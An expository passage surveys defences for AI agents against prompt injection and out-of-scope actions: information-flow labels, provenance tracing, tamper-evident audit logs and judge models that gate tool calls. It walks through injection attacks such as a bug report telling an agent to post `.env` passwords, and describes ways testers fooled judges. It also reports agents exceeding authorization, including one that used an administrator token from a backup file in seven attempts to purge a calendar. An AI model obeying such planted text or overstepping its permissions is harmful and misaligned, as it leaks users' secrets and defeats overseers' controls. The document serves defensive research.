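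LLMbda prevents this with a rule called no-high-upgrade, which stops a program before a decision based on a secret changes something public. The rule also applies to the agent's conversation with the model. If the program would add a message to a public conversation only when a secret is true, LLMbda blocks the message, because the message's absence in other runs would reveal that the secret is false.

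Stopping the program can leak information, since an observer may notice that it didn't finish. Most information-flow systems accept this leak of about one bit per run. It becomes serious if an ordinary loop outside the tracker restarts the program after each refusal, because an attacker can then recover a whole secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues found both the skipped-branch leak and the retry leak in CaMeL. CaMeL's policy checks also roughly halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

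Language models add another complication, because the same input can produce different responses. The theorem therefore compares the probabilities of results in two runs, μ and ν, whose inputs differ only in data the observer may not see. If div(μ) and div(ν) are the probabilities that each run fails to finish, the statistical distance between the observable results satisfies

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

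If both runs always finish, their observable results have exactly the same probabilities. If each run has a 10% chance of getting stuck, the probability of any observable result can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The proof, which Garby and colleagues checked in Lean, covers every program in the language, including code the model writes during a run, and applies to the same interpreter that calls the model.

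Useful agents still need exceptions. In LLMbda, a program can endorse an untrusted value, which relabels it as trusted. For example, an agent might sort an email into one of a fixed set of categories and use the category as the subject of its reply. The program checks that the value is a permitted category before endorsing it, so an attacker can choose the category but can't add text. Each endorsement appears in the code, where an auditor can find it. Garby and colleagues argue that FIDES's exceptions are harder to audit, because nobody can tell from a particular run whether an accepted short answer was harmless or a leak. They also prove that endorsing data as trusted can't weaken the protection of secrets.

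The language was tested with an agent called Randori, which attempted each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times with GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5. The planner writes a program for the task and first tries it on artificial data, where it can correct errors without reading anything an attacker wrote. Only the finished program runs on the real account. Without attacks, Randori completed 75% of the runs with each of the first two models and 65% with MiMo. These figures have margins of error of about 20 percentage points because there were so few tasks.

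Only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The program had endorsed the contents, so the labels no longer protected against the attack. The researchers blocked this attack by removing the ability to endorse, but the share of runs completed then fell to 62.5% with Qwen and 54% with MiMo. About two-thirds of the task-attack combinations required a tool or file that a program written for the user's task would never use. These attacks would usually have failed even without labels, because the planner wrote the program before reading any untrusted data.

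The proof also has practical limits. It treats all data sources as part of the program, and Randori's bank was a simulation written in LLMbda. A developer must still label each source correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool, and the language does not stop a planner from endorsing too much.

### Labels in agent software in 2026

Labels have to pass between programs from different companies. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a server offers tools and a client, usually the harness, calls them. Microsoft's prototypes put the labels in `_meta`, a field the protocol reserves for extra information, so clients that don't use labels can ignore them. A label can apply to a whole result or to one part of it, such as the text of a message. Servers can also publish each tool's policy in `_meta`.

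GitHub's MCP server, which gives agents access to the code-hosting service, can label its results if the client requests it. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, has an experimental setting that maintains a label for the context and checks it before some GitHub tools run, but the setting doesn't yet cover the other tools or support other servers. Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels for servers that don't provide them, but someone has to write a labelling function and choose or write a policy for each tool.

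Microsoft has also added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) follows an attack on an agent that sorts bug reports. An attacker submits a report with a hidden instruction to read the file `.env`, which holds passwords, and post its contents as a public comment. In the example, the developer has switched off the automatic hiding of untrusted data, so the main model reads the instruction:

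| Step | Label on the context afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the bug report | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| It follows the instruction and reads `.env` | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
| It tries to post the passwords | Untrusted, private | Blocked, because comments may contain only public data |

The tool for writing files rejects any call from an untrusted context, so the attacker couldn't have used the report to change the code either. Developers can choose whether calls that violate a policy are blocked or referred to a person. According to Microsoft's documentation, developers can also track labels without enforcing them, to help find policies that would block legitimate work. The feature works only in Python so far, and the quarantined model can answer single questions but can't hold a longer exchange.

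### Who assigns the first label

All of these systems rely on someone to label the data correctly when it enters. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already lets servers describe their tools with four hints, including whether a tool only reads data and whether it contacts the outside world. Microsoft suggests using these to infer labels, treating results from tools that contact the outside world as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. But as the maintainers explain on the official MCP blog (2026), a server can describe a tool as read-only even if it deletes files, so clients must not rely on the hints for security unless they trust the server. GitHub and OpenAI have proposed hints about trust and sensitivity, but the proposal was still a draft in March 2026.

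Even honest labellers can disagree. In Microsoft's account of the GitHub server, issues (the bug reports and requests in a project) are labelled as trusted if they come from a private project. The server's label definitions, in pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), mark all issues as untrusted, because an attacker may control their text. They mark files in a private project as trusted, since only its collaborators can change them. Both approaches depend on an assumption about how people use the project. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a private issue, for example, the text comes from an outsider even though a colleague posted it.

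GitHub's separate system for automated workflows removes untrusted items before the agent reads them. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes how the system labels each item by its author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has approved it. A component called a guard assigns these labels, and a simple reference monitor compares them without interpreting them. Supporting another source of data requires a new guard but no change to the monitor.

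This system gives its highest rating to any code that a project has accepted, including code from outsiders. The GitHub server's definitions label all files in a public project as untrusted, because anyone may have contributed to them. An agent could therefore receive opposite labels for the same file. According to GitHub's documentation, the filter is on by default for public projects but off for private ones. The filter would accept malicious comments from a maintainer's stolen account. The system tracks secret data but doesn't yet prevent leaks.

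Confidentiality labels can be wrong as well. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. When information is missing, the strictest label is safest, but Agent Framework now defaults to it only for integrity. In May 2026, it treated the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. The current documentation gives the default as untrusted and public, and describes this as secure. But if a developer forgets to label a tool that reads payroll records, the framework will treat the records as public, and the confidentiality check won't stop the agent from publishing them.

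## Tracing which sources influenced an action

Even correct labels show only what an agent had read before it acted, not which of those sources influenced the action. A model can summarise a web page, translate it or be persuaded by it, and none of these leaves a copy of the original text to trace. FIDES therefore assumes that everything in the model's input influenced its response, which blocks many harmless actions. Labels can also be lost, for example when an agent saves a note in a memory store that doesn't keep them and reads it back later. Another approach is to record the whole run and work out which sources affected each action.

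### Provenance graphs

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that record how an agent's run unfolded. It represents a run as a provenance graph. The nodes are pieces of information (such as emails and tool arguments) and steps (such as tool calls and writes to memory). The edges show how nodes are related, such as that a step used a document or produced a result. Information enters the run at sources, some of which an attacker may control. Sinks are the tool calls that can cause harm.

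Suppose a principal asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice and notify the accountant. The agent looks up the invoice and the supplier's bank details, then reads an email from the supplier. The email says that the invoice is urgent and that payment notices should also go to an outside address. The agent pays at once, although the invoice isn't due for two weeks, and sends the notice to both the accountant and the outside address. The graph contains four paths:

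| Source | Step | Sink | Evidence for the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice record | The agent copies the amount | Payment | The same amount appears in both |
| Supplier register | The agent copies the bank details | Payment | The same details appear in both |
| Supplier's email | The agent copies the outside address | Payment notice | The same address appears in both |
| Supplier's email | The agent decides to pay early | Payment | None in the log |

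The harness can log which documents a step read and what the step produced. But even the most detailed log can't show that the agent would have waited if it had not read the email. As Wang and colleagues explain, someone has to infer that link, for example by rerunning the step without the email. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on one it never mentions.

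### Reconstructing influence after a run

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, which builds a provenance graph from the log of a finished run. A policy file lists which tools count as sources and sinks. For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint finds the untrusted sources with a path to it and checks whether their content reached the call's arguments. It tries four methods in turn:

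1. It adds a random code to the text that a source returns. If the code appears in the arguments, the agent copied it from there.
2. It looks for shared wording. It divides the length of the longest sequence the two texts share by the length of the shorter text, and reports a match at 0.15 or above.
3. It looks for similar meaning. A small language model converts each text into a list of numbers, and NeuroTaint reports a match if the two lists have a similarity of at least 0.60. This can connect an instruction to forward mail to an address with a later suggestion to copy in an "archiving service" there.
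4. It splits a long source into short passages and compares each one with the arguments, because one planted sentence barely affects the meaning of a whole web page.

None of these methods can detect the supplier's influence on the payment date. When they find nothing, NeuroTaint replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If not, it reports the source as an influence. In one test scenario, a poisoned search result contains a planted instruction that all results must be sent to an outside address before any code runs. The agent uploads its results there instead of running the code as it normally would. The uploaded material doesn't contain the planted instruction, but the agent would not have called the upload tool without that instruction.

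NeuroTaint's result is a model's prediction about a run that never took place, and the model supplies its own confidence score. NeuroTaint removes one source at a time, so it can miss an influence that two sources share. If two emails contained the same false request, the agent might still have acted with only one of them.

NeuroTaint also follows information across sessions by saving its labels with each item in the agent's memory. In another scenario, an agent stores a confidential financial forecast and uses it in a report three days later. Retrieving the forecast restores its link to the original document, but NeuroTaint reports a flow only if the forecast then affects a sink.

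Cai and colleagues tested the system on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, an untrusted source was meant to influence a sink. They compared NeuroTaint with a version of FIDES that treats a path from a source to a sink as evidence of influence. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 influences and raised 16 false alarms, while the FIDES version found 108 and raised 106. The table groups the influences by the evidence needed to find them:

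| Evidence | Scenarios | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by the FIDES version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random code copied | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| Similar passage in a long source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Changed decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |

Most of the missed influences came from text that had been paraphrased several times. False alarms occurred mainly when the agent's text was on the same topic as the source, or when the model could have written it from general knowledge.

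The comparison shows that a path in the log is a poor test of influence, but it provides little evidence about how well FIDES prevents attacks. The original FIDES system, built by Costa and colleagues, would mark the upload call as untrusted because the poisoned search result was in the model's input. On two existing benchmarks that label unsafe actions instead of influences, NeuroTaint and the version of FIDES used in the comparison performed almost identically.

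The main test used the older GPT-4.1 mini, partly because stronger models often refuse suspicious instructions. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent, NeuroTaint detected only 54.7% of the intended influences. Many of the attacks never reached the sink, but TaintBench labels scenarios by what the attack was meant to do, so the undetected influences were not all misses. Claude Opus 4.6 also reviewed the 203 flows that NeuroTaint had reported in the main test, rejecting all 16 false alarms and keeping 179 of the 187 real influences.

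NeuroTaint analyses a run only after it has finished, so it can find violations but not prevent them. By the time it traces the outside address in the payment notice to the supplier's email, the notice has already gone out. The principal can still use the result to find other affected messages, delete a poisoned memory or tighten the rules for the next run.

### Why a review before installation is not enough

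To prevent an action's effect, a system must decide whether to allow the call before it runs. Wang and colleagues describe Agent-Sentry, which builds a provenance graph during the run and checks whether values in sensitive arguments came from untrusted sources. It also compares each call with the user's intent and with learned patterns of behaviour. An agent may therefore be allowed to use a web page's content in a search but not to take an email's recipient from the same page.

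Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PACE* that an earlier review of a tool or skill often can't justify removing the check on each call. They consider a skill whose code always sends an email and whose written instructions tell the model what to put in the body. A safe version tells the model to use a fixed template, while a malicious version tells it to copy in a password. Both versions have the same code and interface, so a reviewer who examines only those can't tell them apart.

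To state the argument precisely, let *O*(*s*) be the probability distribution of what leaves through the mail tool when the secret is *s*. Removing the check is safe if, in every context an attacker could create and for any two secrets *s*₀ and *s*₁,

*d*(*O*(*s*₀), *O*(*s*₁)) ≤ δ

Here *d* is the largest difference in the probability of any outcome, and δ is a small tolerance. The theorem applies when the review gives the same verdict on a safe version and a leaking version, and an attacker can create a context in which the leaking version's *d* exceeds δ. A rule based only on the verdict has to treat both versions alike. It must keep the check for both, because without the check the leaking version would violate the requirement.

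The theorem doesn't apply to a review that can tell the versions apart. A reviewer who reads the written instructions might notice the malicious one, although an attacker could try to word it to escape notice. A review before installation can still keep out obviously malicious skills. Li and colleagues also prove that removing the check can be safe if the code provably doesn't reveal the secret and the secret can't affect the code's inputs. That could hold for a library call with fixed arguments, but not when a model writes the email after reading the secret.

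### The two checks in PACE

Just before each tool call, PACE (Provenance-Aware Capability Enforcement) freezes the arguments so they can't change during the decision, then applies a path check and an effect check.

The path check looks for paths in the provenance graph from secret or untrusted data to an effect that the operator has marked as unsafe. PACE links each argument to earlier data with the same value, and treats anything a tool returned as untrusted. It also recognises secrets in certain altered forms, such as common encodings and hashes. If it finds a path, it looks for the cheapest way to cut it. Past calls have already happened, so only the current call can change. PACE can block the whole call, or it can cut the connection to every argument that secret or untrusted data reached. The cost of the best cut is

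min(cost of blocking the call, total cost of cutting those arguments)

PACE could in principle remove a secret from an email and send the rest, but it nearly always blocks the call. Removing the secret stops the information flow only if the agent would have sent the email regardless of the secret, and PACE usually cannot establish that.

The effect check compares what the call would do with what the principal requested. PACE turns the authenticated request into capabilities with limits like those in a task contract, and the model's output cannot create or widen these capabilities. The tool's description lists the call's effects, including the operation and the resource it acts on. Each effect must match a capability and pass nine tests, including ones for confidentiality, the remaining budget and whether the authority is still current.

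In the invoice example, the path check would flag the payment notice for blocking because the outside address came from the supplier's email. The effect check would also reject the notice, since the principal asked the agent to notify only the accountant. The two checks would disagree about the payment. The path check would flag it for blocking because a tool returned the bank details, even though they came from a trusted register. The effect check would accept the payment because the principal asked for that invoice to be paid.

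Neither check would catch the supplier's influence on the payment date, because the request set no date and PACE leaves the model's decisions out of the paths it cuts. PACE can also fail to track a secret that the model paraphrases, translates or splits into short pieces, which limits the path check in the cases NeuroTaint was built for. The effect check would still reject an email containing the paraphrased secret if the principal had not authorised the recipient.

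### The guarantee and the tested version

The versions of PACE handle the payment differently. In the strict version, a call that the path check blocks stays blocked. If PACE changes a call instead of blocking it, the new call has to pass the effect check again. Li and colleagues prove that no path in the graph from a secret or untrusted source can then reach the unsafe effect. The proof assumes that the graph contains every step of the path, that the labels are complete and that each cut breaks the connection. An undeclared file access inside a tool, for example, would not appear in the graph.

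All the experiments used a more permissive version. It can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check accepts the call, as it would accept the payment. This restores the path from the untrusted data, so the guarantee about paths no longer applies. The permissive version also allows reversible actions that send nothing out and leave no lasting change, even if they exceed the agent's authority or budget. It can also apply a repair that the operator defined in advance, without rechecking the repaired call.

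Under the permissive version's narrower guarantee, an action that is irreversible or sends something out can exceed the agent's authority only through one of these repairs. The guarantee holds only if PACE interprets the request correctly, the tools' descriptions are accurate and every call passes through PACE.

### Results on eight benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested the permissive version of PACE on eight benchmarks with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-27B. They compared it with other defences in 79 comparisons, each covering one kind of attack on one model. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. In the other three, a competing defence let through slightly fewer attacks, but the agent using it completed much less work. PACE lowered the task completion rate by at most 2.9 percentage points on any full benchmark, compared with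 an agent that had no defence.

On AgentDojo, the most successful attack on GPT-5.6 Luna worked every time without a defence, 36.1% of the time against CaMeL and 8.1% against PACE. PACE completed 72.1% of tasks, compared with 57.0% for CaMeL. Li and colleagues ran the competing defences themselves and had to adapt some of them to benchmarks they weren't built for. FIDES, for example, completed none of the tasks on the web benchmark WASP with Qwen, which may partly reflect the adaptation.

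They then tested the parts of PACE separately on 1,167 cases with Qwen. Besides the two checks, these parts include a component that adjusts how PACE carries out its decisions, mainly to avoid needless refusals. The table shows results from AgentDojo; AgentDyn, whose tasks include shopping and work on GitHub; and PASB, which includes attacks on a personal assistant's memory.

| Measure | No defence | Path check only | Effect check only | Complete PACE |
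|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 37.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed, AgentDojo | 76.8% | 13.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Successful attacks, AgentDyn | 25.0% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Tasks completed, AgentDyn | 66.7% | 0% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Successful attacks, PASB | 41.4% | 31.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed, PASB | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The effect check provided most of the protection. The path check also blocked many attacks, but largely by preventing the agent from working. Several partial versions matched the complete system's security results, so the test doesn't show that PACE needs all three parts. The adjustment component mattered most on MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, where adding it to the effect check reduced refusals from 99.3% to 1.6%.

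Complete PACE also reduced task completion more in this test than on the full benchmarks. On AgentDyn, it finished only half as many tasks as the undefended agent. The selected cases had a different mix of tasks, so the loss of at most three points on the full benchmarks may not hold for every use.

The strict version would probably reduce useful work even further. In the AgentDyn records, the path check proposed a cut for 5,842 of 6,647 calls (88%), and the agent could do useful work only because the effect check restored blocked calls. No experiment measured how many tasks the strict version would complete, so nobody has yet shown that an agent can do useful work under the proved guarantee.

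Li and colleagues also tested attacks that adapted to PACE's responses. For each of 30 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, a language model rewrote the injection until the injection succeeded, up to a limit of 50 attempts. The attack succeeded in 21 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE. With only 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate against PACE extends up to 11.4%.

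All 30 goals required something the principal had not authorised, and the effect check is strongest in such cases. Across AgentDojo, 375 of the 629 combinations of task and attack are of this kind. In the other 254, the attacker wants something the agent's authority appears to cover, so PACE must rely on its other tests.

### What an audit record needs

To explain an action after the run, an auditor needs records of the original request, the documents the agent retrieved, each tool call with its arguments and result, and any changes outside the system. The records should also cover the agent's memory reads and writes and its messages to and from other agents. For each item in memory, Wang and colleagues recommend recording its source, when and how the agent created it, and any later changes. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether a stored note came from the principal or from a stranger's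 web page.

The record also has to distinguish what the agent proposed from what happened. PACE records a blocked call as not carried out. If it sends a call but gets no reply, it records the outcome as unknown, because the payment or message may have gone through.

Recording every word the model produces does little to help an auditor find out what caused an action. Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the effort on replay and human review. Replaying a step with a source removed can show whether the agent depended on that source. Reviewers also need a consistent procedure for judging whether the evidence justified a decision. A false note in memory can cause a payment without justifying it, so the record should separate what caused an action from what justified it.

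The agent must not be able to edit the record, as the forged session entries in the three coding agents showed. An outside auditor also needs the record protected from changes by the company that runs the agent. Wang and colleagues found no evidence of such protection in the descriptions of the systems they reviewed. Without it, an operator could delete or reorder entries undetected, which is acceptable for debugging but not for an outside audit.

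Li and colleagues describe one solution, although they didn't include it in the version they tested. Each entry gets a code computed from a secret key, the entry itself and the code before it:

*z_j* = MAC(*k*, *z*_(*j*−1), entry *j*)

MAC stands for message authentication code, and the HMAC used in macaroons is one type. Changing or removing an entry in the middle breaks the chain from that point on. But anyone who holds the key *k* can compute a new chain, so this protects against the operator only if the operator does not have the key. Deleting the latest entries leaves a valid shorter chain, which can be detected only if someone has kept a separate copy of the most recent code.

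Detailed records create a privacy risk because they may contain passwords, confidential documents and personal data. Wang and colleagues recommend recording no more than necessary, encrypting the records, and limiting who can read them and how long they are kept. These measures can conflict with an audit, since the information removed for privacy may be what the auditor needs. One possible compromise is to protect the order of the steps and the links between them with codes that an auditor can check without reading the contents. The auditor could then detect a missing or reordered step, but couldn't tell whether an inferred link was correct. For example, if NeuroTaint wrongly traced the early payment to the supplier's email, a tamper-proof record would still contain the error.

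## Detecting actions that are permitted but outside the task

The supplier's email could lead the agent to pay an invoice two weeks early because no rule forbade it. To catch actions like this, some systems use a judge, a second language model that reads a description of each proposed call and decides whether the call belongs to the task. A judge interprets the request instead of applying a fixed rule, so it can miss an out-of-scope action or flag a legitimate one.

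### What the judge needs to read

Security testing is a hard case for a judge, because a scan that a client ordered for one machine may be a crime on another. For *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 security tasks in which the most direct route to the goal crossed a limit in the request, such as a ban on touching a particular machine. Agents built on models from five companies produced 100 runs with 4,897 tool calls. Five professional penetration testers labelled every call, and a majority judged 7.7% of the calls out of scope.

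The expert testers were unanimous on 88.1% of calls. When the researchers scored each tester against the majority of the others, the average F1 was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. That is a reasonable ceiling for a judge's score, since the testers disagreed on the remaining calls.

In one run, the task instructions allowed the agent to read the helpdesk tickets visible to an analyst's account but forbade it to change who owned a ticket. The helpdesk's documentation listed an internal address for reassigning tickets. The agent proposed a GET request to that address that would have made the analyst the owner of a hidden ticket. GET requests normally only read a page, so a monitor that sorts calls by request type would have recorded a harmless read. Recognising the violation requires knowing both that the instructions forbade ownership changes and that the address makes them.

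Caldwell and colleagues gave eight models five different amounts of information. The smallest was the proposed call and a policy that was the same for every task. The next three added, in turn, the user's request, the agent's earlier calls, and summaries of what those calls returned. The largest included the complete results and the agent's reasoning. The table shows the scores of GLM-5.2, which had the highest F1 of the eight (0.66), and Claude Opus 4.8, with costs at June 2026 prices.

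| Information given to the judge | GLM-5.2: violations caught | GLM-5.2: flags that were right | GLM-5.2: cost per 1,000 calls | Opus 4.8: violations caught | Opus 4.8: flags that were right | Opus 4.8: cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and proposed call | 0% | 0% | $0.79 | 2% | 55% | $6.79 |
| The same, plus the request | 79% | 40% | $1.38 | 94% | 39% | $4.20 |
| The same, plus earlier calls | 87% | 50% | $3.22 | 86% | 45% | $9.76 |
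| The same, plus summarised results | 86% | 51% | $4.81 | 86% | 45% | $16.56 |
| Everything | 86% | 53% | $6.01 | 84% | 46% | $17.64 |

The request made by far the largest difference. Seven of the eight models caught fewer than 5% of violations without it, while all eight caught between 60% and 94% when it was included.

Giving the judges the history of earlier calls had mixed effects. GLM-5.2 improved on both measures, while Opus 4.8 missed more violations but raised fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed even more. The share of violations it caught fell from 81% to 43%, while the share of its flags that were right rose from 42% to 58%. More context therefore doesn't necessarily make a judge safer.

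Caldwell and colleagues recommend giving GLM-5.2 the request and earlier calls where cost matters. Where a single violation would be unacceptable, they recommend giving Opus 4.8 only the request, although that combination flagged 19% of all calls. They ran each combination only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance. They also didn't test whether an attacker could mislead the judges, and inputs with more history contain more text that an attacker could have written.

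*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests guardrails on a similar problem by placing each operation in four authorization contexts. One configuration, PolicyGuard, gave an invalid answer on 67 of 160 inputs. A gate therefore also needs to block a call when the judge returns no usable verdict, as Claude Code and Codex do.

### Why most alarms can be false

Violations made up 7.7% of calls in *ScopeJudge* because the tasks tempted the agents to commit them. They are probably much rarer in ordinary work, so a larger share of a judge's alarms would be false. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 calls are out of scope, and a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate calls. It would catch 9 violations but also flag about 100 legitimate calls, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

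In general, if a share π of calls is out of scope, and the judge catches a share *r* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

share of alarms that are right = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

When violations are rare (π is small), the false-alarm rate *f* matters most. GLM-5.2's recommended setting corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 7%. At one violation per 1,000 calls, it would raise over 700 alarms in 10,000 calls, and about 1% of them would be correct. The false-alarm rate might be lower on ordinary work, where fewer legitimate calls come close to a limit.

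One remedy is to send only consequential calls to the judge and let a fixed rule admit the others. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how OpenAI does this in Codex. In their illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review, and the judge checked the other 720. Applying the same proportions to the example gives these results:

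| Calls the judge checks | Violations caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 9 of 10 | 100 | 8% |
| 720, including all 10 violations | 9 of 10 | 7 | 56% |
| 720, including 7 of the 10 violations | About 6 of 10 | 7 | 47% |

The filter removes most of the false alarms because it removes most of the legitimate calls, but the judge can't catch a violation that the rule has let through, as the last row shows. The calculation also assumes that the judge is as accurate on the 720 calls as on the rest, but calls that leave the sandbox may be harder to judge.

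### Judges in deployed agents

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all use judges in their products. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, OpenAI's *Auto-review* and Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describe the following designs:

| System | Calls the judge checks | What the judge receives | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project and other calls that no rule has allowed | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The agent looks for a safer way; after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total, a person takes over or an unattended run ends |
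| Codex, Auto-review | Calls that would otherwise need a person's approval, mainly those that leave the sandbox | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls and results | The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user; 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, interrupt the work |
| Chrome, User Alignment Critic | Every action the planner proposes | The user's goal and a description of the action, without the web page | The planner tries another plan and can hand control to the user after repeated refusals |

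#### Claude Code

Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file, and users accepted 93% of these prompts. In auto mode, a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers them instead. It works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage reasons about the same information and can clear the call. The second stage never examines calls that the first let through, so it can reduce false alarms but can't find more violations. Anthropic measured these error rates:

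| Stages used | False alarms, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If one call in 1,000 were a violation, the two stages together would raise about 48 alarms in 10,000 calls, 8 of them correct. The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which the agent tried to help but exceeded what the user had authorized. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't authorized it to overwrite the project's history.

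Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the default on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with a study of 1,053 paid testers, who each encountered one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

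Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, also attacked auto mode with synthetic examples. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

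BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much worse results from a separate stress test that deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets next to each other. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 out-of-scope actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones (20%). The classifier missed 70% of the out-of-scope actions that reached it. These figures imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier because a rule had already allowed them. The stress test's miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from actions in real sessions, but the test shows how much can depend on which calls the rules exempt.

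#### Codex

In OpenAI's sample, the judge refused 7 of the 720 calls it reviewed. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In a larger set of real requests to leave the sandbox, the judge refused 0.9%, so at most 0.9% of the requests were false alarms. In synthetic tests, it caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The share of injections caught drops to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and tampering with data, though Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the additional missed actions too minor to block.

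If the judge refuses a call, the user can approve one retry of exactly that call. The judge then reviews the retry and treats the approval as evidence, but it can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on 72 prompt injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.83% with Auto-review on, so the judge stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without it, so the test provides little evidence of how well Anthropic's judge works. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards.

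#### Google's agents

Besides using the judge, Chrome restricts which websites the agent may use for a task, and the agent is supposed to pause for the user's permission before completing a purchase or sending a message. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, describes the same judge in Chrome's auto browse feature. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives a miss rate or a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can assess the judge's design but not its accuracy.

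Google's coding tool Antigravity gained a similar mode in October 2026. According to Agentpedia's *Antigravity Auto Mode & Auto-Accept*, a separate agent reviews commands that need to run outside the sandbox. It lets safe, reversible ones run and refers risky ones to the user.

### Whether a model can be the gate

Bhattarai and Vu want the gate to be a deterministic program. If the gate is a model, the text that misled the agent may mislead it too. OpenAI's experience supports this objection, since its testers found ways to trick Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system ever to give deterministic guarantees, and write that it "sacrifices determinism for expressivity".

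A fixed gate doesn't have this weakness. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with and without a gate that refused certain named destructive operations. One agent tried seven times to purge a calendar, using every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate refused each time. Agents attempted a forbidden operation in 5 of 90 steps with the gate in place, and carried one out in 4 of 60 runs without it under neutral instructions. These numbers are small, and the study's planned comparisons were all inconclusive. The test was also easy for a gate, because the forbidden operations could be listed in advance.

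Supporters of judges reply that nobody can make such a list for a limit that first appears in the user's request. Caldwell and colleagues conclude from their results that a policy fixed in advance can't enforce scope. Their experiment shows that a judge needs to see the request. But in the first row of their results, the judge was told to allow whatever the user's instruction authorized and wasn't shown the instruction, so near-total failure was almost inevitable. The experiment also didn't test rules written after the request arrives. *Trident* and *ToolFence* write such rules before the agent reads any outside material, and a program can then enforce them.

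In the helpdesk case, a rule that allowed only logging in and reading tickets would have blocked the reassignment. But writing that rule would have required the addresses of the ticket pages, which the agent learned from the helpdesk's documentation during the run. Without that documentation, a rule-writer would have had to choose between a broad rule that allowed the violation and a narrow one that blocked the task.

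Some requests are too vague for either method. In an incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. A judge can't tell which branches the user meant, but it can detect that the request is unclear and the deletion irreversible. A fixed rule could do the same only if its author had expected this operation.

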